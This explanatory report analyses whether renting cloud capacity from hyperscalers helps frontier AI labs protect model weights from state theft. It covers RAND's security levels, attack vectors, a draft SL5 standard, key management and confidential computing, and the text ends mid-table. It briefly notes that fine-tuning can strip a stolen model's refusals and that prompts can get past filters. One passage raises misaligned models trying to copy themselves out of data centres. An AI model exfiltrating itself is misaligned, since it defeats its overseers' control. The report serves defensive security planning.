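# Big-tech cloud security as a safety benefit for frontier AI labs

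## Where model weights are kept and why their theft matters

Frontier AI labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, do much of their work on rented computers. The largest providers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their cloud businesses. (Google also develops frontier models, so it supplies some of its own computing.) Labs rent because they need computing power, but some people also defend the arrangement on safety grounds. They argue that a hyperscaler can protect a model from foreign intelligence services better than a young company could alone. Critics answer that each provider exposes the model to its own staff, machines and buildings, all of which give a thief more ways to reach the files that hold the model's weights.

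### What a thief gets

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed layout of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those operations. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers become useful. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose study of weight security supplies much of the field's vocabulary, focused on weights because they are the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

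A thief avoids all that expense. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power for inference (running the trained model to answer requests). RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, logs, and user accounts that the developer can close, are separate from the weights, so the thief can leave them out. Developers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals, as Thiergart, co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI data centres, pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025). The developer also cannot recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted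 at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, "and arguably two", citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

Distillation imitates a model's abilities without taking its weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes an attacker who sends a model large numbers of automated queries, collects the answers, and trains a smaller and cheaper model on the pairs. RAND still includes mimicry in its list of threats. Physical security does little to stop it, because the attacker uses the model as a customer, but logging the queries and spotting suspicious patterns helps.

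Unauthorised use of a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. Someone with a stolen password, or a prompt that gets past the filters, can make the model do things its developer forbids. But the weights stay where they are, and the developer can then revoke the password, fix the filter and read the logs.

The security of the host's data centre matters less for protecting a lab's research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a valuable technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights are a discrete digital object that a lab can isolate on secured servers. Weight files are also very large, and terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a few lines of code. The choice of host therefore matters most for protecting weights, though a thief who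 gets them may also learn some of the techniques behind them.

### One model, many copies

During training, the weights sit in the memory of many specialised chips, called accelerators, which constantly exchange updates over a fast internal network. At this scale some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The training software therefore regularly saves the state of the model to storage as a checkpoint, so that a failure doesn't mean starting again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a checkpoint is also "a portable copy of the model". A checkpoint from late in training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

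If one site lacks the electricity or cooling for a large training run, the developer spreads the run over several sites, and the model's data travels between them. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cable, and warn that attackers can try to intercept traffic on such links.

After training, researchers load the weights to test the model and to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Every fine-tuned version is a new set of weights to protect. The lab's own staff also start using the model in their daily work. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected them to scale back.

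Offering a model to the public requires many more copies of its weights. A server uses the weights to produce each token, so every group of accelerators that serves customers needs a full set in memory, and a popular model needs many such groups, often in several data centres. RAND treats training, research, internal use and the public interface as separate environments to defend, along with a fifth in which another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

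Unless the lab owns the data centre, the host's employees run the machines at each of these stages, except for laptops. A lab can train a model with one cloud company and serve it to the public from three. This matters because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the least secure one. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a known route to theft and observes that one such copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.

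### Who guards what

A lab can rent computing capacity from a hyperscaler or a smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave or Fluidstack, or it can build its own data centre. Many labs combine these options. The choice determines which security work the lab pays a provider to do instead of doing it itself.

The *Shared Responsibility Model* published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon looks after the buildings, the hardware, the network and the bottom layers of software, including the virtualisation layer that divides one physical machine among several customers. Customers rely on Amazon for all of the physical protection, but some other duties fall to both. Amazon patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its operating systems, and each trains its own employees.

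How a lab and its cloud provider divide security duties depends on the service. A lab that rents virtual servers must configure and update the operating system and set the firewall. If it puts checkpoints into Amazon's storage service instead, Amazon also runs the operating system, and the lab is left with encryption choices and the rules on who may open the files. Amazon is therefore at fault if a burglar reaches the servers, but the lab is at fault if it leaves a checkpoint readable to half its workforce, a mistake that physical security can't fix.

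This arrangement divides duties but not access, because the company that controls the hardware and the lowest software layer works underneath everything the customer installs. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres: users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators want protection from malicious code that tenants may bring in. Confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use, is meant to address the model owner's concern by making the data unreadable even to the operator.

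A smaller cloud company also shares security work with the lab, but the contract may divide it differently, and the lab has to find out how well the company does its part. A lab with its own data centre does all of this work itself, including hiring guards, vetting technicians and monitoring the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls each machine). It still relies on outside suppliers for chips and network equipment.

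### A scale for attackers and defences

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each grade describes a single operation by its staff, duration and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the grades in full.

| Level | Grade of attacker it should stop | Upper limit of one operation | Example |
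|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A disgruntled employee |
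| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state help such as intercepted communications | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state puts first |

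The steps between security levels are uneven. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, so a host that can handle everyday espionage may be far from ready for a state's most important operation. The definition of SL5 is also more cautious. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but RAND required only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly thwart" a state's most important operations.

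The scale covers insiders, meaning people whose jobs give them access to the systems concerned, only from SL3 upward. RAND says that its SL2 threat model leaves them out and that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Whether a cloud company's technician counts as a lab's insider is disputed, and the answer can determine whether a lab has reached the level it claims.

A level also describes a whole system, so a cloud company cannot supply it alone. SL3 requires guarded data centres, but also an insider-threat programme, tight limits on which employees can access the weights, and suppliers whose security matches the lab's own. SL4 adds confidential computing and four independent layers of defence. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. Its experts agreed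 closely about the lower levels but very little about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. The guess is now more than a year old, but it suggests that SL5 was still far off at the time.

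### The case for hyperscalers, and the case against

The safety argument for hyperscalers bundles together three claims that can be true or false independently.

The most direct argument for big-tech clouds is that they protect weights better. A lab that rents from one gets encryption, key management, access controls and isolation from other customers, all maintained by engineers with years of experience running such systems. RAND supports a modest version of this argument, saying that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud providers, and that home-made security products are more likely to open new holes than to close known ones. But this advice is for SL1, the security level meant to keep out amateurs, and it is not aimed at frontier labs with large security teams. It is weak evidence that clouds protect weights better against spies.

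Hyperscalers also have threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of who is attacking whom and how. Because they run email, networks and servers for a huge number of customers, they can notice an attacker's habits in one place before the attacker turns up in another. This private knowledge should be valuable, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. But that secrecy also suggests that hyperscalers miss a good deal themselves. It's also not clear that a lab has to store its weights with a cloud company to get this benefit, because the company could warn it anyway.

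The remaining claim is that hyperscalers have more secure data centres, with better guards, better-screened staff and more closely inspected equipment. The best evidence for this is that the same companies run classified clouds for the US government, up to Top Secret. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to what Top Secret material requires, and very few firms have any experience of providing it. But labs serve the public mostly from ordinary commercial data centres. The experience may carry over to those buildings, but the special construction and cleared staff do not automatically come with it. Ordinary security certificates are not enough to establish the claim either. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most widely used standards and found that they were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls remain a sound foundation.

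The counterargument is that cloud partners widen access to the weights. Each host adds administrators, technicians, executives who can give them orders, contractors, remote-management systems and, in shared facilities, other customers' software on neighbouring machines. RAND's list of attack routes includes vendors with access to information, as well as bribery and extortion of staff. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or unworkable. In the strongest version of the objection, a senior executive at the cloud company decides to steal the weights and sends someone with physical access to copy them from a running server.

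A hyperscaler can protect weights better than a lab does, but each additional host creates another opportunity for theft, so the overall risk depends on how much safer each host is and how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of theft each year is 2 percent at a lab's own data centre and 1 percent at a hyperscaler. Moving the weights to one hyperscaler halves the risk. Keeping full copies with three, if their failures are independent, raises it to 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3 percent, which is higher than the lab's original risk. If each hyperscaler's risk were half a percent, the combined risk for three would be about 1.5 percent, still lower than the lab's. Nobody has published real values for these numbers.

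## Threat analysis: what it would take to stop a state from stealing weights

The closest thing to published values for these risks is the expert estimates in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined the five security levels. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and scores each one for every grade of attacker. The scores don't separate theft through a cloud company from theft through the lab itself, but they allow a rough estimate of how much a good cloud host could help.

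### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers gathered possible attacks from these interviews and from the literature, then looked for a real case in which each had worked. They kept an attack if they found such a case, if more than one expert vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, as with several attacks specific to AI.

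The experts then judged how feasible each attack was. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of carrying out the attack. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, revised them after comments, and held workshops where people could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND describes the published scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, and it disregarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

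For a top-priority operation by a leading state (OC5), 20 of the 38 attacks score 5. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, and a frontier lab or a hyperscaler ought to do better. RAND also counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief nearer to the weights, even if several steps remained. The scores therefore do not show that such a state has 20 separate ways to steal a model, each with an 80 percent chance of working.

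Other features of the method can understate the threat. Each score describes one operation, but RAND says that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 standard operations (OC4) a year. Defenders also tend to overestimate what an attack costs. A way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little.

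The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, wiretaps, tampering with suppliers and spies. The scores are therefore least reliable for several of the attacks that a data-centre operator does most to prevent.

### How much of the problem a host can solve

The table below divides the attacks between labs and hosts, according to who could do most to stop each one when a lab rents its computers. RAND did not make this division, and some of the placings are debatable, but moving two or three of them would not change the overall split much.

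| Who can do most | Number of attacks | Number scoring 5 for a top-priority state operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 6 | 1 | Direct physical access to sensitive systems; getting past door controls; defeating hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover; side-channel attacks (reading secrets from power use, timing or stray radio signals) |
| Lab | 11 | 7 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; finding exposed credentials; stray copies of the weights; devices kept elsewhere; outside code in the lab's software; flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of that software's supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; extraction of weights through queries; distillation |
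| Both | 21 | 12 | Software flaws (four kinds); gaining extra privileges; attacks on the access-control system (four kinds); configuration mistakes; weaker alternative logins; reaching isolated networks; wiretaps; planted devices; bought-in services and equipment; vendors with access; bribery, extortion and other human intelligence (five kinds) |

On this count, a perfect host would remove 6 of the 38 attacks, or about 16 percent. It would help with another 21 and do little about the remaining 11, which the lab must stop itself. These counts don't measure risk, because nobody knows how often attackers try each method. But a top-priority state operation has a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding with 7 of the 11 attacks left to the lab, and with only 1 of the 6 that a perfect host would remove. Part of this gap arises because, when an attack consists of defeating a particular defence,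 such as hardware protection, RAND assumed that the victim had that defence.

Good security in one row of the table can't make up for poor security in another. RAND gives the example of a breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, so better guards at a data centre would not have prevented it. A patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years.

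The host's contribution looks more valuable when the attacker is a state. Nine attacks score 1 for everyone up to crime syndicates and more than 1 for states. (RAND's text gives the number as eight, but its table contains nine.) Five of the nine are in the host's row: side-channel attacks, getting past door controls, defeating hardware protections, armed break-in and military takeover. A fortified data centre therefore adds little for a lab that worries mainly about criminals, but a lab that worries about states needs one, and few labs have any experience of building them.

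Whether cloud hosting helps or hurts security is harder to judge for the 21 shared attacks. A hyperscaler may well find and fix software flaws faster than a young company does. But bribery and extortion each score 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for a top-priority state operation, and renting computers gives the attacker a second set of employees to bribe or extort.

### What SL5 demands

RAND's outline of SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4. Someone must supervise everyone who enters the place where the weights are stored, and the key hardware needs formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what it should. Software and hardware must come from the lab itself or an extremely reliable supplier. In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined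 and capable state.

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn that outline into a specification. Their SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. They want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

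The draft contains 43 controls in ten families. The two largest families cover systems and communications (11 controls) and the supply chain (nine). The rest cover access, configuration, identification of devices, buildings, programme management, personnel, purchasing, and the integrity of software and data. Nearly all the controls add to entries in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

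These 43 are only the measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will build on IL6, a US Defense Department standard. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of the controls, describes IL6 as the standard for cloud providers that work with secret information. A hyperscaler that already meets IL6 therefore has a head start on SL5, though most of the measures described below go beyond IL6.

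The design centres on what the draft calls a weight enclave, a group of machines in one building that hold the weights and run only approved, cryptographically signed code. The enclave is part of a larger private network with no connection to the internet. Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how much data can leave each second, so a thief who gets past every other defence still can't remove the weights in a reasonable time.

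If, for example, the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware limits output to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who took over the whole outgoing channel would need about 230 days to copy them. The same channel could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but probably far too little for a popular public service. The draft does not specify the actual limit. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people need. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

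The enclave rules would also change how labs train models. A lab could have enclaves in several buildings but could not network them directly. Anything too large for the limited channel would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites.

The buildings follow parts of the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken shell, normally without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals inside. The racks that hold the weights need more shielding, enough to cut the power of stray signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of five grades of vetting, including equipment suppliers'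 technicians, needs an escort who has it.

A lab can't add this kind of construction to a finished data centre at short notice, and chips take even more planning. The draft calls for accelerators that block the rest of the server from reading their memory, encrypt everything they send to one another, run only signed code and resist tampering. Chip companies have to include these features before a design goes to manufacture, so customers need to request them years in advance. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation still depends on the server's main processor. Commercial accelerator makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, although a host's technician is well placed to attempt one.

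The draft's network supports development, training and the lab's internal use of a model, but not public use, and the public can't reach any part of it. Thiergart had already asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at SL5 in any form. The task force has in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research and whose best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. Such a lab could keep an unreleased model at SL5. If it then served the same weights to the public from ordinary data centres, a thief could steal a copy there instead of attacking the enclave.

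### Who could provide it

Hyperscalers are well placed to meet some of these demands. They have land, power supplies, construction teams and long experience running guarded sites. They also have influence over chip design, because they buy accelerators in very large numbers and may design their own. A lab that asked a chip company for a costly security feature would be more likely to get it if a hyperscaler asked too. Once the feature exists, though, a smaller cloud company can buy the same chips.

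Other requirements need government involvement. Private employers can ask staff to fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but they can check the answers only against sources they may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting inherently limited and are unsure whether it can be good enough for SL5. The strongest network encryption devices, certified by the US National Security Agency (NSA), are available only to the government and its contractors. The draft also allows a company's own security chief to certify its secure rooms, but lists the value of that certification as an open question.

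Government security procedures are also hard to apply to labs. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that the usual separation of secret projects would slow research too much. She proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary.

Ordinary commercial clouds fall short of SL5 because customers reach them over the internet. A hyperscaler also has little reason to pay for shielded rooms and specially vetted staff in buildings whose customers only want to run websites and databases. A classified cloud comes closer, but Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both support full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most determined states.

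Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government lead a two-to-three-year national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. The NSA would help labs and hyperscalers search their code for weaknesses. The government would release some of the anti-tampering technology it has so far kept to itself. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and the passwords of real insiders.

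The most expensive part is a new kind of data centre. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would first build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

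Nevo argues for involving the government because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. This argument applies to hyperscalers as well as labs, so commercial competition seems less likely to produce SL5 data centres. Nevo wants the tools to exist before anyone decides whether to use them, and says building them would not in itself slow AI progress.

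One weakness of the plan is that a few government sites holding the best models of several labs would be an obvious target for the rare billion-dollar operations that SL5 is supposed to stop. The sites would have to be much better defended than today's data centres to make up for that. Labs can't rent SL5 from anyone today, and if Nevo is right about existing facilities, the current safety case for hyperscalers has to rest on the lower levels, up to about SL4.

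### Attackers with AI tools

All these estimates assume a certain amount of human skill, and AI is making that skill easier to obtain. Nevo warns that attackers can try a new AI tool on existing weaknesses immediately, whereas defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems. Still, Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies with AI-powered security systems rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024.

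In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a zero-day in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs on many of the world's servers. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. She said people had considered this a high bar for a model until then. Several generations of stronger models have followed o3, so the result is now a minimum for what models can do.

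RAND scores finding and exploiting a single zero-day at 2 for a capable professional working alone, 4 for a crime syndicate and 5 for an intelligence agency. Having a large stock of zero-days ready to use scores 1, 2 and 4 for the same attackers. If AI can find such flaws cheaply, the scores for weaker attackers should move towards those for states. RAND marked seven attacks as likely to change very fast: tricking staff, cracking passwords and all five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark zero-days, where o3 made its advance.

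Software that replaces human attackers affects a security level's definition differently from its checklist. RAND defines each grade of attacker by how capable an operation is, so three people with software that does the work of seven more would match the ten professionals of OC3. The definition of SL3 already covers this smaller team, because an SL3 system must stop any attacker in that grade.

RAND's 2024 checklist for SL3 does not change as attackers become more capable. It requires two independent layers of defence, while SL4 requires four, partly because states have access to large numbers of zero-days. If criminals acquire a similar supply, a lab could complete the SL3 checklist and still fail to stop the criminals it was written for. A host that met the requirements two years ago would need to test its defences again.

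Some defences should remain effective longer than others as attackers use better AI. A language model can write a convincing email to an administrator, but it is much less help in breaking into a building. A hardware limit on outgoing data works equally well however skilled the attacker is. This favours hosts with strong physical security, but it also shifts the remaining danger towards staff, passwords and code, where the lab has more of the responsibility.

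The model itself may also become a kind of insider. The threats to SL5 that Thiergart and colleagues list include misaligned or compromised models that try to copy themselves out of the data centre. They expect many defences against states to help here too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to this problem.

### Adding up the risks

The earlier example with invented numbers considered only theft from a data centre. A fuller one has to include theft through the lab, since the lab keeps its own staff, code and passwords wherever it runs its models. Let *a* be the chance that someone steals the weights through the lab in a given year, and let *h* be the chance for each host. If all these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

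P = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Each bracketed term is the chance that one route stays closed, and their product is the chance that all of them do. The values below are purely illustrative. The lab's own risk is 10 percent throughout, and a lab's own data centre counts as a host with a 10 percent risk.

| Where the weights are | Risk at each site | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
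|---|---|---|
| The lab's own data centre | 10% | 19.0% |
| One hyperscaler | 2% | 11.8% |
| Three hyperscalers | 2% each | 15.3% |
| Six hyperscalers | 2% each | 20.3% |
| Two hyperscalers and one weak host | 2%, 2% and 10% | 22.2% |

With these numbers, moving to one hyperscaler cuts the total risk by more than a third. Each additional hyperscaler adds some of that risk back. Five are still slightly safer than the lab's own site, at 18.6 percent, but six are riskier. Adding one weak host to two hyperscalers leaves the lab at greater risk than using six hyperscalers.

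The total risk cannot fall below the lab's own risk. Even with a host that nobody could break into, the total would be 10 percent, only 1.8 points lower than with one ordinary hyperscaler. If the lab instead halved its own risk to 5 percent and stayed with that hyperscaler, the total would fall to 6.9 percent. A lab that already has a good host may therefore gain more from improving its own security than from looking for a better host. This conclusion depends on the lab being the weaker party. If the lab's risk were 1 percent and the host's 10 percent, the host would matter far more.

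Independence is the least realistic assumption here. Several hosts may use the same accelerators, network equipment or open-source software, and one flaw could expose them all. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each hyperscaler's 2 percent comes from a flaw common to all of them. The total for six is then about 16.1 percent instead of 20.3. It falls because a thief who knows the common flaw could already have used it against the first host, so the others add less new risk. The lab also gains less from switching, because the next hyperscaler will have the same flaw.

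A determined thief also breaks the assumption of independence, usually to the lab's disadvantage. The formula assumes that each host faces separate attackers, but a state that fails against two well-defended hyperscalers can send the same team to the third host, along with whatever it has learned. The weak host's 10 percent might have been a fair estimate when nobody was trying very hard, but it would be too low once that host had become the easiest way to a frontier model. However, a thief with a limited budget can't attack six hosts as thoroughly as one, so the figures for many hosts are somewhat too high.

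### What a host cannot protect

A state that fails to get the weights may still learn how to make them. The later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which they call algorithmic insights. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A state with plenty of chips could use stolen insights to get much more out of them and train a strong model of its own.

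The report lists 44 ways to steal such insights. Its experts thought human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures were highly feasible routes for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores for stealing weights, however, bribery and the other kinds of human intelligence all score 1 for the two weakest grades.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. Only the lab can do this. A hyperscaler can encrypt the storage where researchers keep their notes, but it can't decide which researchers should know about a new training method or stop them discussing it with friends.

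Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give insights a separate scale of five security levels. They say that protecting insights requires suitable weight security first, plus further measures. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thought spies were more interested in the weights. The lower insight levels are mostly ordinary good practice. At levels 4 and 5, the lab would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications and have them work in isolated, shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt daily work more than weight security at the same level does.

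## How cloud infrastructure shields weights, and how the design has been tested

If hyperscalers guard weights better than labs could, much of the advantage should come from how they build and run their servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell technology meant to stop their own employees from accessing customers' data. Amazon's version, the Nitro System, is a useful example because Amazon has published the design, paid an outside firm to review it and mathematically proved parts of it correct.

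### Getting into a running server

A thief can reach a server in person or over a network. Guards and door controls limit physical access but can't eliminate it, because someone has to go in to replace failed hardware. For network access, AWS requires its administrators to use hardware security tokens and short-lived credentials. Software on each machine copies the activity log to a central system that the security team runs, and the team gets an alert if the copying stops.

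Those controls limit and record what administrators do. Nitro is meant to remove their access to customers' data altogether. An administrator of an ordinary hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines, can usually look inside all of them. Amazon built Nitro without that ability. It underlies every type of virtual server that Amazon has launched since the beginning of 2018, and AWS (2024) describes three main parts:

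- Nitro cards are separate pieces of hardware that control the server and handle its storage and network traffic, apart from the processor and memory that the customer uses.
- A security chip oversees start-up, so that the machine runs only approved firmware, and blocks unauthorised changes to it.
- The Nitro hypervisor does little more than allocate memory and processor time.

The hypervisor has no networking software and never initiates communication with the rest of the system. It only waits for commands. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, any attempt by the hypervisor to initiate communication would therefore be a clear sign of a fault or break-in and would raise an alarm.

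AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro machine, read a virtual machine's memory or open data on encrypted storage. Administrators do maintenance through a small set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data. These limits make rare faults harder to diagnose, because Amazon's engineers can't examine the live machine and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate test hardware.

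Nitro benefits a lab because a spy who bribes or tricks an ordinary Amazon administrator should gain much less than at a company whose administrators can log in anywhere. The people who matter most to security are then the smaller group who write and approve Nitro's software or can physically access the machines.

### Who controls the keys

Encryption protects weights on disks and on the network, though some of it is optional. Nitro always encrypts the storage inside a server, but customers can still choose unencrypted network storage. A thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint can't use it without the key, so the protection depends largely on who can obtain the key.

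The usual way to protect weights is envelope encryption. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key that stays inside a key management service. Software that needs the weights sends the service a request to decrypt the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on protecting models while they run, points out that a thief then needs permission to use the service, which is harder to get unnoticed than a copy of a key. The lab can log every request and, for a particularly dangerous model, keep the service offline except when loading the weights.

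The lab has to decide where to run this service. The cloud company's own version is the easiest to use, but the company has physical and network access to it and could bypass the lab's rules. The lab's own account is another weak point, because someone who takes over one of the lab's administrator accounts at Amazon could find the encrypted weights, look up which key protects them and edit the rules to allow decryption.

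A lab can instead run the service on its own machine, possibly at another company. It then has to secure the connection to the service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that building the service securely may be difficult. The remaining option is to generate the key inside the protected environment that runs the model and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this. But some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the lab may have to keep one running at all times to avoid losing the key.

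Even encrypted weights are worth guarding, because a spy agency can store them until it steals the key or breaks the encryption. This is a smaller worry for weights than for diplomatic secrets, since a leading model usually falls well behind within a few years.

### Protecting weights while a model runs

Mathematicians have found ways to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say these are not ready for models of this size. To run the model, the host's machine must therefore hold the weights in unencrypted form at some point.

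Confidential computing tries to confine that moment to a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. Hardware prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory. Debugging tools are disabled because they could reveal what a program is doing. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of the software it is running.

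Attestation begins as the machine starts, when a security chip computes a short code from each piece of software before that software runs. Changing even one file changes the code. The chip signs the codes, and a key service compares them with the ones the lab expects. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes a related feature that ties a key to a particular set of codes, making the key unavailable if the software changes.

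An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the lab and the host to inspect the source code, build the software separately and confirm that their builds match. The lab must also revoke approval for old versions. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired enclave with a known flaw, which will still pass attestation, and use the flaw to get at the weights.

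All three hyperscalers sell confidential computing products: Nitro Enclaves at Amazon, Confidential VMs with Confidential Space at Google, and Confidential VMs at Microsoft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say these provide some of the guarantees a confidential system needs. The products differ in whom the lab has to trust. With Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor isolates the enclave. The security firm Trail of Bits says in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) that users must assume this hypervisor works correctly and isn't malicious. Google and Microsoft rely on features of Intel and AMD processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory to keep even the hypervisor from reading it. A lab using those products depends less on the cloud company's software and more on the chip makers.

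In theory, the Intel and AMD approach is stronger against a dishonest host, but this depends on whether the chips can resist an attacker with physical access to the machine.

Accelerators complicate this because they are separate from the main processor, and the weights have to travel between the two. Some accelerators have their own protected environment, where they decrypt incoming weights and encrypt the results before sending them out. If only the accelerator can obtain the key, the weights are never readable anywhere else on the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Nvidia's H100 as an example of an accelerator with built-in support for this.

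Otherwise, a lab can attach an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the main processor and block all other software from using it. The simplest way is to treat the virtual machine as the enclave, but this puts a whole operating system inside the protected area and gives attackers more code to exploit. The weights also travel unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach "is not airtight".

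### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that handles unencrypted weights. The design treats all other software on the server as untrusted, so engineers can change it freely without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has signed.

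The table combines this design with the key exchange from the white paper. The first five steps happen when a server loads the model, and the last two repeat for every request.

| Step | What happens | Where the lab still depends on the host |
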